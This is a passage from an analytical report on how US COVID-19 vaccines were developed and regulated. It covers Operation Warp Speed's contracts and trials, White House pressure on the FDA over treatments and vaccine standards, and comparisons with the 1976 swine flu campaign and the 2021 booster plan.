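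Companies used data from older vaccines built on the same platform to skip or postpone some animal studies. One company had more than ten earlier toxicology studies and saw no need for new ones. At least half of the companies first injected volunteers before finishing certain animal studies. This exposed them to some extra risk, although the first trials were small.

### Overlapping the trials

A company normally finishes one phase of trials and studies the data before it pays for the next. One company told GAO that it would usually spend six months reviewing Phase 2 data before starting Phase 3, but had taken three weeks in 2020. Every company that had reached Phase 3 by January 2021 started it before its Phase 1 trial ended.

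Vaccine trials normally run one phase at a time, partly to save money, because the later phases are the most expensive. Overlapping the phases therefore mainly put money at risk. It also slightly increased the risk to volunteers, since a side effect that took months to appear would have affected tens of thousands of people instead of a few dozen. But all the companies still collected early safety and antibody data from small groups first.

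To save time, one company also did not look for the lowest effective dose. It picked one that volunteers tolerated and that had the best chance of working, and accepted that it might be larger than necessary. That can matter when vaccine is scarce, because halving the dose would let the same bulk vaccine protect twice as many people.

### Who took the financial risk?

At-risk manufacturing means making a product in quantity before anyone knows that it works. *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID‐19* explains that companies usually avoid it because they would have to throw the stock away if the trial failed. The polio foundation took the same risk when it ordered Salk's vaccine in 1954. At-risk manufacturing is safe for patients as long as the regulator still waits for the trial and checks each batch, the step where the polio campaign went wrong.

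GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) describes how the contracts shared the risk in different ways. Moderna received $430 million in April 2020 for trials and other development work. In August the government agreed to pay it $1.2 billion for 100 million doses, in instalments that did not depend on FDA authorisation. Pfizer took no development money. The government promised it $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but would pay only after authorisation and as the doses arrived. Pfizer therefore bore the risk that its vaccine would fail, but the advance order guaranteed it a customer if the vaccine worked.

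If Moderna's vaccine had only an even chance of working, the expected waste on the August contract was about $600 million. If early production saved 10,000 lives, that waste came to $60,000 per life, less than a quarter of what Medicare paid for each year of life gained through early access to cancer drugs. Saving that many lives was realistic, since the United States recorded about 13,000 COVID-19 deaths a week in February and March 2021.

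One clause in Moderna's contract is harder to defend. The company would earn an extra $3 a dose, up to $300 million in total, if the FDA authorised the vaccine by 31 January 2021. The FDA received none of this money and did not change its criterion for authorisation, but the government was paying a company to get a regulator's decision by a certain date.

### Why six vaccines?

The government also reduced its risk by backing six vaccines, two on each of three platforms. Pfizer and Moderna used mRNA. Janssen and AstraZeneca used a harmless virus to carry genetic instructions for the spike protein, and Sanofi and Novavax injected the protein itself, a method that existing vaccines used. The first orders were for 600 million doses, so that there would be enough if some of the vaccines failed.

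Suppose each of the six vaccines had a 30 per cent chance of success. If they succeeded or failed independently, the chance that at least one would work was 88 per cent. If the two vaccines on each platform always succeeded or failed together, it was 66 per cent. If all six had used one platform and succeeded or failed together, it would have been 30 per cent. The true figure for Warp Speed's portfolio was probably between 66 and 88 per cent. Only money was at risk, because the FDA would still judge each vaccine separately.

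### How an event-driven trial works

The Phase 3 trials compared the vaccines with a placebo and counted the people who fell ill. These trials were event-driven, meaning they were designed to end after a set number of cases rather than on a fixed date. Researchers judge whether a vaccine works mainly from the cases, and volunteers who stay well in either group add very little information.

| | Pfizer | Moderna |
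|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 43,548 | 30,420 |
| Cases in the placebo group | 162 | 185 |
| Cases in the vaccine group | 8 | 11 |
| Efficacy | 95.0 per cent | 94.1 per cent |

Efficacy is the share of cases that a vaccine prevents. In each trial, the vaccine and placebo groups were almost the same size and faced the virus for about the same time. Pfizer's trial had 8 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, so the efficacy was roughly 1 − 8/162, or 95 per cent. If the vaccine had done nothing, the 170 cases would have split about evenly, and chance could not plausibly explain so large a difference. With that many cases, the true efficacy was very likely between 90 and 98 per cent. The vaccines also prevented severe illness. All 30 severe cases in Moderna's trial were in the placebo group, according to a summary by the University of Washington (2021).

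High infection rates made these trials fast. For its main result, Pfizer followed about 17,500 people in the placebo group for an average of six and a half weeks after the vaccine should have taken effect. The group had 162 cases in that time, or about 25 a week. If the virus had been a tenth as common, the same trial would have needed about 15 months to reach that number. A programme with the same money but a rarer disease could not have matched this speed. The placebo volunteers faced the same virus as everyone else, so being in the trial did not add to their danger unless they took fewer precautions.

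The programme also saved time by sharing trial sites and laboratories between companies. *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure* describes how a federal network harmonised the protocols for trials of different vaccines so that their results would be comparable. This improved the evidence. Pfizer ran its own trial but used the FDA's definition of a case, which was a symptom plus a positive test.

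Independent monitoring boards, but not the staff assessing side effects, could see which volunteers had received the vaccine. Pfizer's trial also had a rule for stopping early if the vaccine appeared to make the disease worse. The rule would apply if the vaccinated group had so large a share of the severe cases that chance would produce a share that large at most 5 per cent of the time.

### What the fast trials could not show

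The shorter safety follow-up risked weakening the evidence and harming patients. Companies seeking a licence typically submit at least six months of data on the whole study population, whereas the first two COVID-19 vaccines had a median follow-up of about two months. The FDA accepted this on the grounds that most vaccine side effects appear within six weeks. But a trial can also miss a rare side effect that appears within minutes. Early reports put severe allergic reactions to Pfizer's vaccine at 11 per million doses. Pfizer's trial gave volunteers about 43,000 doses, so one would expect about half a case, and it excluded people with a history of severe reactions to vaccines. Six months of follow-up would not have helped detect these reactions. In April 2021 the FDA and CDC recommended a pause in the use of Janssen's vaccine after six recipients developed a rare and severe type of blood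 clot.

Early authorisation also cut short the placebo comparison, because the placebo volunteers could then get the vaccine, as *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* points out. Researchers therefore lost the best way to measure how long protection lasted. That loss seems acceptable for a vaccine that prevented 95 per cent of cases, but would be much harder to accept for one that prevented half.

### Paying for vaccines and judging them

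Warp Speed chose and paid for the vaccines, and the FDA decided whether anyone could use them. Peter Marks, the head of the FDA's vaccine centre, had helped to plan Warp Speed, but he left in May 2020 and went back to the FDA. The official overseeing the reviews was therefore not responsible for the programme's success. A similar programme for another technology, such as the ones some people have proposed for AI, would also need someone outside it to decide whether the technology could be used.

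The programme and the FDA were not fully separate, because both answered to the same health secretary. The FDA also advised companies on trial design, which is normal practice. According to *Advancing development of medical countermeasures*, the FDA reviewed the endpoints and statistical power of federally supported trials under its usual processes, so that a successful result would support approval. This saved time because companies did not have to repeat a trial that had measured the wrong thing, and it helped maintain the standard because everyone knew the criterion before the results came in.

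In October 2020 Moncef Slaoui, the programme's chief adviser, revealed that it had urged companies not to apply for emergency authorisation until they had significant amounts of vaccine to distribute. STAT reported this on the day the FDA released its two-month safety rule, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Sets Stringent Vaccine Approval Standards After White House Reverses Its Block*. The advice fits the approve-or-wait rule, since authorising a vaccine doesn't save lives if there are no doses to ship.

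### Where it fell short

By late March 2021 the FDA had authorised three of the six vaccines. Disappointing early results had delayed Sanofi's large trial, and neither AstraZeneca nor Novavax had applied for US authorisation. The programme had planned for a fourth platform, using viruses that can still multiply, but none of its six vaccines used it. Merck was developing two vaccines of that kind but dropped both in January 2021, and later agreed to help make Janssen's.

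At-risk manufacturing went badly at Emergent BioSolutions, a contractor that made bulk vaccine for both Janssen and AstraZeneca. In early 2021 its Baltimore factory contaminated a batch of Janssen's vaccine with material from AstraZeneca's, spoiling up to 15 million doses. Quality checks caught the mistake before any of the batch reached patients, unlike Cutter's defective polio vaccine in 1955. Emergent had already shown signs of strain. The Defense Department had lent it quality control staff who were due to leave in mid-February, but GAO found that they had to stay until mid-April because the company was still recruiting.

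The programme also missed its production goal. Companies had released 63.7 million doses by 31 January 2021, about a fifth of the 300 million, and 226 million by 29 March. At the pace of the previous five weeks, the total would have passed 300 million around 20 April. Some accounts give January as the deadline for all 300 million doses, but GAO describes it as the date for the first ones, which the programme met. Without at-risk manufacturing, though, few doses would have been available that winter.

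Distributing and administering the vaccines was a separate problem. State and local officials told GAO they often did not know how many doses would arrive or when. Before vaccinations began, the CDC had made about $340 million available to states and other local authorities for preparation, or roughly $1 for every $38 the government had committed to vaccines. When buying vaccines, the government also gave their makers priority for scarce supplies, which by March 2021 was starting to crowd out producers of other life-saving medicines.

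The name Operation Warp Speed probably did not help public confidence, since it emphasized speed to people who worried that the vaccines were rushed. Its effect is hard to separate from the effects of the election campaign, the novelty of mRNA and false rumours. Health officials and medical groups told GAO that fewer nursing home staff than expected were willing to be vaccinated, and blamed misinformation for some of the reluctance. The Biden administration dropped the name in January 2021 but kept the partnership, with much the same leadership structure.

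## Why did the FDA give way on COVID-19 treatments in 2020 but not on vaccines?

The White House pressed the FDA for quick decisions throughout 2020, and the agency did not always resist. In March it authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for COVID-19 patients on very little evidence, then revoked the authorisation in June. In August it authorised plasma from recovered patients the day before the Republican National Convention, and its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, badly overstated the benefit. A month later President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election on 3 November, but Hahn refused to shorten the safety follow-up that prevented this.

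Much of the inside account comes from a 2022 report by the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. Democrats led the panel, as PBS NewsHour's *House panel says Trump staffers pressured FDA to authorize unproven COVID-19 treatment* (2022) notes, and the report's wording is partisan. But it quotes emails and text messages from 2020, and Hahn, whom Trump had appointed, described the main events in a transcribed interview. The report is therefore good evidence of who asked for what, but weaker evidence of motives. The subcommittee's companion report accuses the White House of also pressuring the CDC, by taking over its communications with the press and trying to block its scientific reports.

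### Hydroxychloroquine

On 19 March Trump told reporters that hydroxychloroquine could be "a game changer". Two days later he cited a French study of 36 patients and called for doctors to use the drug immediately. Mehmet Oz, a television doctor, emailed the White House about the same study on the morning of 28 March, and the coronavirus coordinator forwarded his message to Hahn within the hour. The FDA issued an EUA that day.

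The health department had been pushing for the drugs too. Rick Bright ran the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the federal office that develops and buys medicines for emergencies. According to his later whistleblower complaint, as described by BioPharma Dive, scientists at BARDA and the FDA had concluded that the evidence didn't show the drugs to be safe and effective. But on 23 March the department's top lawyer directed Bright to make donated supplies of chloroquine, a close relative of hydroxychloroquine, widely available. Bright described the EUA as a compromise that at least kept the drugs inside hospitals. BARDA then formally asked the FDA for it.

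In the memo that ended the authorisation, FDA (2020) listed the evidence it had relied on. The drugs stopped the virus in laboratory dishes. According to a brief report, 100 Chinese patients did better than an undescribed comparison group. In the French study, the 20 patients who took hydroxychloroquine cleared the virus faster than a non-randomised comparison group. The FDA reasoned that less virus might mean a better recovery. It was therefore using viral load as a surrogate endpoint, with even less evidence than it had for CD4 counts in 1991. The agency limited the EUA to hospital patients who could not join a trial.

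The decision was probably lawful under the loose test for emergency use authorization (EUA), but the FDA still appears to have bent its standard. Government scientists had doubted the drugs days earlier, the pressure was intense, and no new trial results had come out since.

The FDA could have avoided one of its mistakes when it authorised hydroxychloroquine in March. It relied on published papers that compared the amount of drug that builds up in the lungs with the amount that stops the virus in a dish, and the lungs seemed to hold plenty. But most of the drug in the lungs is trapped inside cells, whereas the laboratory figure was for drug free in the fluid. In May, FDA pharmacologists reassessed the same papers. They compared free drug with free drug and found that the authorised doses would leave far too little to stop the virus. A dose large enough to work would have been toxic.

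Randomised trials found that hydroxychloroquine did not help COVID-19 patients. In a trial of 150 patients in China, the median time to a negative test was eight days with the drug and seven without it. The much larger RECOVERY trial in Britain also found no benefit. In its final results, about 27 per cent of patients on hydroxychloroquine died within 28 days, against 25 per cent on usual care. The FDA revoked the drug's emergency use authorisation on 15 June. The authorisation alone can't explain the harm the drug had done by then, because prescriptions had risen by nearly 2,000 per cent in March, mostly before the FDA acted. Doctors could already prescribe it off-label.

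Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, wanted the FDA to reverse its decision on hydroxychloroquine. His volunteer medical adviser, Steven Hatfill, drafted a new request and picked the Henry Ford Health System in Detroit to submit it, telling a cardiologist there never to mention Hatfill's name together with the White House. The hospital system applied on 6 July for permission to use the drug in early infections and as prevention. FDA Commissioner Stephen Hahn later told the Select Subcommittee that some of Navarro's pressure had been inappropriate. The FDA refused the request in about the second week of August. Refusing was easier than in March because trial results were available and few others in the administration still backed the drug.

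### Convalescent plasma

Convalescent plasma is the liquid part of blood from people who have recovered from an infection, and it contains antibodies that might help others fight the same virus. The Mayo Clinic ran a large programme that gave it to COVID-19 patients outside trials. The programme had no randomised control group, so it could not show directly whether plasma worked.

The FDA was preparing an EUA for the second week of August when Francis Collins, the head of NIH, and other officials objected that there was too little evidence of benefit. The agency agreed to look at more data. According to press reports that the Select Subcommittee cites, Trump complained to Collins that the doctors were hurting his polling numbers and wanted the EUA by Friday 21 August, three days before the convention. When the deadline passed, he accused a "deep state" at the FDA of stalling. Hahn called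 him the same afternoon to say that a decision was close or already made. The FDA issued the EUA on Sunday 23 August, and Trump announced it at a press conference that day.

Hahn told the reporters that if the data held up, plasma would have saved 35 of every 100 people sick with COVID-19. The figure came from an email that Peter Marks, head of the FDA's vaccine centre, had sent him the night before. Marks described a 35 per cent improvement in survival after seven days among patients under 80 who were not on ventilators and got plasma within three days of diagnosis. All of these patients had received plasma, and the comparison was between those given plasma rich in antibodies and those given plasma with fewer.

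The 35 per cent figure was also a relative reduction in deaths. If 10 in 100 patients die with weak plasma, and strong plasma cuts deaths by 35 per cent, strong plasma saves three or four people in 100. Calling this a 35 per cent improvement in survival is also wrong, because survival can't rise by more than about 11 per cent when 90 patients in 100 already live. Hahn apologised on Twitter the next day without clearing it with the administration. The health department then had the FDA cancel its contract with the consultant who had advised him to apologise.

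The RECOVERY trial later randomly assigned more than 11,000 hospital patients to plasma or usual care, and 24 per cent died in each group. A later American trial found that antibody-rich plasma reduced hospital admissions among outpatients who received it early in their illness.

The FDA's decision on plasma is easier to defend than its decision on hydroxychloroquine. The agency waited when NIH objected, and the analysis of antibody levels was a new finding. But the finding came from a narrow subgroup, where chance results are common, and it arrived just as the president lost patience. On 19 August a political appointee sent Hahn a table of plasma studies to help "give us cover in our decisions". The pressure probably brought the decision forward, and it certainly shaped how officials described it.

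### Why two months?

FDA staff settled on the follow-up rule for vaccines in the summer of 2020, after reviewing when past vaccines' side effects had appeared. They told the vaccine companies about it while those companies were designing their Phase 3 trials.

At an event that BioPharma Dive covered, Marks explained the choice of a median follow-up of two months after the last dose. Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, typically appears about six weeks after a vaccination. Transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord, can take closer to three months. With a two-month median, about half the volunteers would have been followed for more than two months, and some for nearly three. Marks called the choice "reasonably aggressive". The FDA also wanted to see that protection did not fade within weeks.

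The FDA's requirement of a median of two months' follow-up could only catch fairly common problems. Pfizer's trial vaccinated about 21,800 people, so roughly 10,900 of them would have at least two months of follow-up. If a delayed side effect affected one person in 3,600, there would be about a 95 per cent chance of at least one case in that group.

### The guidance and the White House

Companies already knew the rule, and in September the FDA tried to make it public as formal guidance. An executive order of October 2019 had tightened control over such documents, and the White House used it to make agencies submit pandemic guidance to its budget office before publication. The FDA submitted its guidance on 21 September, according to a New York Times article that Friends of Cancer Research reproduces.

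Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, objected two days later. He questioned the need for two months of data, argued that the FDA was changing the rules mid-trial, and suggested that Hahn was listening too much to his career scientists. That evening Trump called the plan a political move and said the White House might not approve it. Hahn met officials from the White House and the health department several times and rejected their changes. He told the Select Subcommittee that reporters would obviously notice any change and that it would further reduce confidence in the vaccine.

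By 29 September Marks was impatient and wrote to Hahn that the ambiguity was causing more problems than a decision either way would. He also circulated a draft briefing paper for the FDA's vaccine advisory committee, with an appendix summarising the advice the agency had given to companies, including the two months. The FDA posted the paper on 6 October. Hahn told the White House that it was coming but did not ask for permission. The Washington Post's *White House clears Food and Drug Administration coronavirus vaccine standards* reports that the White House approved the full guidance shortly afterwards, with the standards unchanged. Meadows telephoned Hahn with the news. That evening Trump called the rules "just another political hit job".

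Blocking the FDA's vaccine guidance would have changed little by itself. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner on Pfizer's board, said he could think of few cases where officials had caused so much political controversy for so little practical effect. To get a vaccine out sooner, the White House would have had to overrule the FDA on a particular application. Health Secretary Alex Azar had the legal power to do that, but he had described the dispute to Congress as a molehill and confirmed that the companies already knew what the FDA wanted.

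### Was Meadows right?

The Los Angeles Times' *White House nixes tougher FDA guidelines on vaccine approval* reports that an anonymous official told the Associated Press there was "no clinical or medical reason" for the extra checks. That is false as stated, because Marks had given clinical reasons. Meadows could have argued more convincingly that Congress had written a loose test for emergencies, that COVID-19 was killing thousands of Americans a week, and that the FDA was asking for something closer to the evidence for a full licence. The two-month median follow-up was also a judgement, and Marks himself said that seven weeks would do.

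His complaint about changing the rules is weaker, because the FDA had told companies about the two months of follow-up that summer. The complaint may have some merit in the case of Pfizer, whose trial began in late July. The company was still talking about having results by the end of October, and Roll Call's *FDA releases high coronavirus vaccine standards despite White House resistance* reported that it was unclear whether that timetable allowed for one month of follow-up or two.

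Trump had said in September that he had "tremendous trust in these massive companies" to judge their own vaccines, but the companies sided with the FDA over Meadows. Politico reported that White House officials were citing the concerns of vaccine developers, but Gottlieb said he knew of no drug maker that had objected, according to Fierce Pharma (2020). Albert Bourla, Pfizer's chief executive, said his company had never discussed the guidelines with the White House and never would. The biotechnology industry's trade association had already asked Azar to release them.

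### The pledge and Pfizer's missing analysis

Nine vaccine companies had promised in early September to apply for authorisation only after a Phase 3 trial had shown their vaccine was safe and effective. The pledge ruled out applications based on antibody levels or small early trials, the sort of evidence on which the FDA had authorised hydroxychloroquine. It did not mention two months of follow-up, so a company could still have applied with less.

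Pfizer was the only company that could have had results before the election. Its trial allowed an independent committee to look at the data after 32 cases of COVID-19 and again after 62. To pass at 32 cases, the vaccine had to be at least 77 per cent effective, so no more than six of the cases could be in the vaccinated group. Given how effective the vaccine turned out to be, only one or two would have been expected there, so it would almost certainly have passed.

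Pfizer never carried out its planned analysis at 32 cases. William Gruber, who ran the company's vaccine trials, told STAT that Pfizer decided in late October to drop it and discussed the change with the FDA. During those discussions, the laboratory stored the volunteers' samples without testing them. It resumed testing on 4 November, the day after the election, and found 94 cases. Pfizer announced on 9 November that the vaccine worked, and Trump accused the company of holding back the news to hurt him.

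A more specific allegation surfaced in March 2025. After the 2024 election, GSK, a rival drug company, had given federal prosecutors its account of what Philip Dormitzer, a former head of vaccine research at Pfizer who had moved to GSK, had told its staff (SAN's *Pfizer allegedly delayed COVID vaccine data until after 2020 election* summarises the Wall Street Journal's report). Fox Business' *Republicans subpoena former Pfizer exec over timing of COVID vaccine clinical tests* quotes GSK's statement that Dormitzer had described a slowing down of results before Pfizer would have had to disclose them. GSK did not claim that Pfizer had withheld finished results. Aboulenein and Erman report that Dormitzer says GSK misinterpreted his comments. Bourla has said that the timing had nothing to do with politics. Grayer's *House committee subpoenas Pfizer executive in probe of alleged Covid vaccine delay*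 reports that the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee asked for Pfizer's records in May 2025 and later subpoenaed Dormitzer.

The stored samples fit GSK's version, but Pfizer could also have had innocent reasons for storing them. Thirty-two cases is little evidence on which to vaccinate a country, and outside experts were urging Pfizer to wait. A positive result in October would have been of little use anyway, because the trial would not reach the two-month median follow-up the FDA required until mid-November. Pfizer may also have wanted to avoid announcing a vaccine days before an election, when half the country would have distrusted the news, which would be a political motive of a sort but not a plot against Trump. Because of the FDA's rule, the pause probably did not delay anyone's dose, though it did change what voters knew on 3 November.

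### The call on 11 December

Pfizer applied on 20 November. Britain authorised the vaccine on 2 December, and Meadows summoned Hahn and Marks to his office the same day. The FDA's advisory committee met in public on 10 December and backed the vaccine. That evening, Hahn told Meadows that the agency had decided to authorise it.

Early the next morning Trump tweeted at Hahn to "get the dam vaccines out NOW". Meadows then called Hahn. Newspapers reported that he told Hahn to resign if the FDA had not authorised the vaccine by the end of the day. Hahn gave the Select Subcommittee a less definite account. He said Meadows was "very demonstrative" and broke off in the middle of a remark that might have been about Hahn's job. When Hahn asked what he meant, Meadows hung up. The FDA issued the EUA that night.

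If it was a threat, it came after the committee had met and the agency had decided, so it could have sped up authorization by hours at most. It also let people who already distrusted the vaccine say that the FDA had approved it to save the commissioner's job.

### What did the rule cost?

Pfizer had its results on 9 November and applied eleven days later. Without the rule, it could perhaps have applied about a week sooner. If it had also kept the 32-case analysis and succeeded at the end of October, it might have applied three weeks sooner. The FDA's review took three weeks in any case. Moderna had its first results on 16 November and applied on 30 November, so the rule delayed its application by two weeks at most.

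How many deaths the rule caused depends on who would have received the early doses. Nursing-home residents were at highest risk, and COVID-19 was killing roughly 5,000 of them a week that December. If every resident had been vaccinated one to three weeks earlier and the vaccine had prevented four-fifths of the deaths, 4,000 to 12,000 people would have been saved. But the first US shipment was only 2.9 million doses, health workers needed many of them, and pharmacy teams did not start visiting nursing homes until ten days after the EUA. If only a quarter of residents would have been vaccinated sooner, the rule caused 1,000 to 3,000 deaths.

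The FDA's caution led to those deaths, but it also added some safety, which the vaccine turned out not to need, and may have preserved some trust. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who would definitely or probably take a vaccine fell from 72 per cent in May to 51 per cent in September. In an Axios-Ipsos poll that autumn, 57 per cent had at least some trust in the FDA. Other polls found that most people expected Trump to force the agency to authorise a vaccine too early.

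One per cent of American adults is about 2.6 million people. If one in 500 of them died for lack of a vaccine, about 5,200 would die. The rule would therefore have had to persuade between 0.2 and 2.3 per cent of adults to take the vaccine to save as many lives as its delay lost. That is a small part of the 21 points that Pew's figure had lost since May. The figure recovered to 60 per cent in November, but Pfizer and Moderna had announced excellent results by then, so nobody can tell how much the rule contributed. Still, the delay seems reasonable given what the FDA knew in September, though a six-month rule would be harder to justify.

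### Why were vaccines different?

The FDA also resisted pressure in August, when it refused to bring back hydroxychloroquine, even though it lacked most of the things that people credit for its firmness on vaccines.

| | Hydroxychloroquine, March | Hydroxychloroquine, August | Plasma, August | Vaccines, September to December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large randomised trial | None | Showed no benefit | None | Under way, then positive |
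| Follow-up or evidence rule set in advance | No | No | No | Yes |
| Public committee meeting | No | No | No | Yes |
| Government scientists | Doubtful | Opposed | Divided | Behind the rule |
| Applicant | BARDA | Hospital system | Health department | Pfizer, then Moderna |
| Recipients | Hospital patients | Early cases and healthy people | Hospital patients | Healthy people |
| FDA's decision | Authorised | Refused | Authorised | Kept to two months |

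In August, the FDA did not need a written rule to refuse a drug that had failed in a large trial. A rule is more useful when the evidence is promising but incomplete, as Pfizer's would have been in October. Hahn could then point to a numerical requirement that companies had known about for weeks, and everyone would have noticed if he had relaxed it. He had no such requirement for plasma, and few outsiders could have said what evidence the FDA would have required a month earlier.

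Public meetings helped the FDA resist pressure on vaccines. Advisory committees can't bind the agency, which later approved aducanumab against its advisers' recommendation. But preparing for a meeting gave staff a routine reason to publish the rule when the White House would not clear it. Marks also promised a public meeting for every vaccine, so a weak application would have faced a day of questions from outside experts.

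The unity of the career staff explains less than it seems to. Reuters reported in August that Marks had said he would resign if the administration pushed through a vaccine before it was shown to be safe and effective. The threat was serious because his departure would have frightened the public. But Marks also supplied the plasma figure that Hahn misused. He held firm on vaccines and went along on plasma within about six weeks, which suggests that the circumstances mattered more than his courage.

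Industry's interest was probably a stronger influence. In both cases in the table where the FDA gave way, the applicant was the government. BARDA requested the hydroxychloroquine EUA after the health department gave its director orders, and the department's preparedness office put forward plasma. No company had to publicly support either claim. A vaccine application needed data that only the manufacturer held, and manufacturers had good reasons to wait. They hoped to sell to hundreds of millions of people who were already nervous, and a scandal over one vaccine would have hurt the rest. Pfizer's competitors were weeks or months behind, so a common rule did not put them at a disadvantage. Companies can't be relied on to behave this way when the public is less suspicious; Biogen, for example, wanted aducanumab approved.

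Vaccines are given to healthy people, so the FDA had a good reason to write a strict rule. This reason made Meadows's opposition harder to defend in public, but it does not explain why the rule survived.

The treatment decisions also affected the vaccine review because they came first. BioPharma Dive linked the worry about political interference in vaccines to the FDA's apparent surrender on hydroxychloroquine and plasma. Hahn had publicly apologized for overstating plasma's benefits only a month before Meadows called him about the two months of follow-up the FDA wanted for vaccines. By then, reporters were watching the vaccine review closely, and Hahn had seen how giving the White House what it wanted damaged his reputation.

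## What happens when the White House announces a vaccine campaign before regulators decide?

The White House lost its 2020 fight over how long to monitor vaccine volunteers. In 1976 and 2021, it instead announced vaccination campaigns before scientists had settled who needed the vaccines. After such an announcement, an official who concludes that fewer people need the vaccine has to break a public promise to say so.

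### Swine flu, 1976

In January 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with flu, and one died. The CDC found that some had swine flu, a virus related to the one scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught it, but investigators found no spread between people outside the base. The next health secretary commissioned an official study of what followed, *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), which drew on files and interviews.

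The CDC's outside advisers met on 10 March. Most privately put the chance of a pandemic somewhere between 2 and 20 per cent, but none gave a number aloud. Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked what evidence would make the government stockpile the vaccine instead of injecting it, and got no answer. David Sencer, the CDC's director, then wrote a memo that combined making the vaccine and giving it to 213 million people in a single "go or no go" choice. Only the decision to manufacture was urgent, because companies had about two weeks to order the eggs in which they grow the virus. One of President Gerald Ford's advisers called the memo "a gun to our head", because news of a refusal would leak.

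On 24 March Ford asked a room of scientists whether anyone objected. Nobody spoke, though one later regretted staying silent. Ford then appeared before reporters with Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the inventors of the two polio vaccines, and said he wanted $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child".

The case for vaccinating everyone weakened over the next few months, but the campaign went ahead. No new outbreak appeared, and trials showed that a single dose worked poorly in children. In June, Sabin changed his mind and argued for stockpiling the vaccine. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, who then refused to bottle it. In July, Ford asked Theodore Cooper, his top health official, whether anything had changed. Cooper replied that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. This was accurate, but only because officials had never given an estimate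 that they could lower. In August, after a then-unexplained illness (Legionnaires' disease, which isn't flu) killed people who had attended a convention in Pennsylvania, Congress passed a law that directed injury claims to the federal government instead of the companies.

Vaccinations began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people. In November doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, the nerve disorder the FDA had in mind when it later set its two-month rule. The government suspended the campaign on 16 December, and the pandemic never came. Vaccinated people seemed to be eleven times as likely to develop the syndrome, though the risk was only about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of dying from it about 1 in 2 million. At those rates, roughly 380 of 40 million vaccinated people would develop the syndrome and 20 would die from it.

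The FDA's vaccine bureau doesn't seem to have bent its standard. Federal scientists ran the largest flu vaccine trials yet, and the government held the vaccine back from children until a second round had settled their dose. The announcement mainly constrained the separate decision on whether to use the vaccine at all. Making the vaccine was sensible even if a deadly pandemic was unlikely. If the virus had a 2 per cent chance of spreading, and then a 2 per cent chance of killing the million Americans that the health secretary had projected, the expected toll was 400 deaths. But stockpiling the vaccine would have offered much of the same protection, and would have risked paralysis only if the virus returned and people were vaccinated. Sencer objected that flu would spread by air travel faster than clinics could vaccinate people, which they expected to take two or three months. That was a serious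 argument in March, but much weaker by the autumn.

Neustadt and Fineberg concluded that Ford wanted to protect the public and was not playing party politics. In *Reflections*, the study's closing chapter, they wrote that he should not have been "out front", a point they thought too obvious to need arguing. His health secretary had offered to make the announcement for him.

### The booster announcement of August 2021

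By the summer of 2021 the Delta variant of the coronavirus was spreading, and vaccinated people were catching it. On 18 August Surgeon General Vivek Murthy announced a plan to offer boosters to all adults who had received the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine, starting in the week of 20 September. Each person would become eligible eight months after the second dose. The White House transcript (2021) makes clear that the FDA first had to evaluate a third dose independently and the CDC's advisory committee had to recommend it.

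Rochelle Walensky, the CDC's director, presented figures on how well two doses prevented infection.

| Group | Earlier effectiveness | Later effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| New York State residents, May to July | 92 per cent | 80 per cent |
| Mayo Clinic patients, Pfizer | 76 per cent | 42 per cent |
| Mayo Clinic patients, Moderna | 86 per cent | 76 per cent |
| Nursing-home residents, March to August | 75 per cent | 53 per cent |
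| Frontline workers, before and during Delta | 92 per cent | 64 per cent |

Protection against hospitalisation was holding up in the American data, but only about 7 per cent of the virus samples sequenced in the main hospital study were Delta, and early reports from Israel suggested more severe disease among people vaccinated longest ago. Murthy said the vaccine's most important purpose was to prevent hospitalisation and death. The case for boosting every adult therefore rested on a forecast that protection against severe disease would soon fall as well. The forecast was reasonable, but five days earlier Walensky had said that most people did not need boosters yet, and neither company had yet asked the FDA to authorise them.

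### Did planning require a public date?

A reporter at the briefing asked why the administration had not waited for the FDA. Murthy replied that officials had promised to tell the public when they saw a worrying signal, and that nobody could start a booster campaign "with a flip of a switch" because pharmacies, states and nursing homes needed time to prepare. Anthony Fauci, the president's chief medical adviser, added that governments that waited for something bad to happen before responding to COVID-19 had always fallen behind.

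Lead time is a good reason to order doses and warn pharmacies, much as Operation Warp Speed had manufactured doses before the trials ended, but it is a weaker reason to promise boosters to all adults. Under the eight-month rule, the people due in September were those vaccinated in January, mostly health workers, nursing-home residents and other older people. Some states did not open vaccination to every adult until 19 April, so a healthy 25-year-old who got a first Pfizer dose that day would not have been due a booster until January 2022. Like Sencer, the administration decided more than it had to, since it could have announced a plan for older people and left the rest open for months.

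The plan also differed from Trump's pressure in 2020 because the FDA's acting commissioner, Janet Woodcock, publicly backed it. Her support allowed the White House to say that health officials had made the decision, but it also meant FDA reviewers would have to contradict their own chief if they found the evidence too weak.

### Who would run the Pfizer review?

Two of those reviewers had already lost an argument with Woodcock over full approval of Pfizer's vaccine, which until then had been available only under an EUA. They were Marion Gruber, who directed the FDA's vaccine office, and her deputy, Philip Krause. Krause (2024) gives his side of the dispute in *Written Testimony of Philip R. Krause, M.D*.

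Pfizer completed its application on 16 May 2021, and the FDA's formal deadline for a decision was January 2022. Gruber's office planned to finish by mid-October, then offered 15 September after Peter Marks asked for an earlier date. On 19 July Woodcock and Marks took the review away from Gruber and Krause and put Marks in charge. They cited rising Delta cases, their view that states could not require an unlicensed vaccine, and their hope that licensing would persuade hesitant people to get vaccinated. The FDA licensed the vaccine on 23 August, 23 days before the date Gruber's office had offered. The Defense Department and New York State announced mandates the same day.

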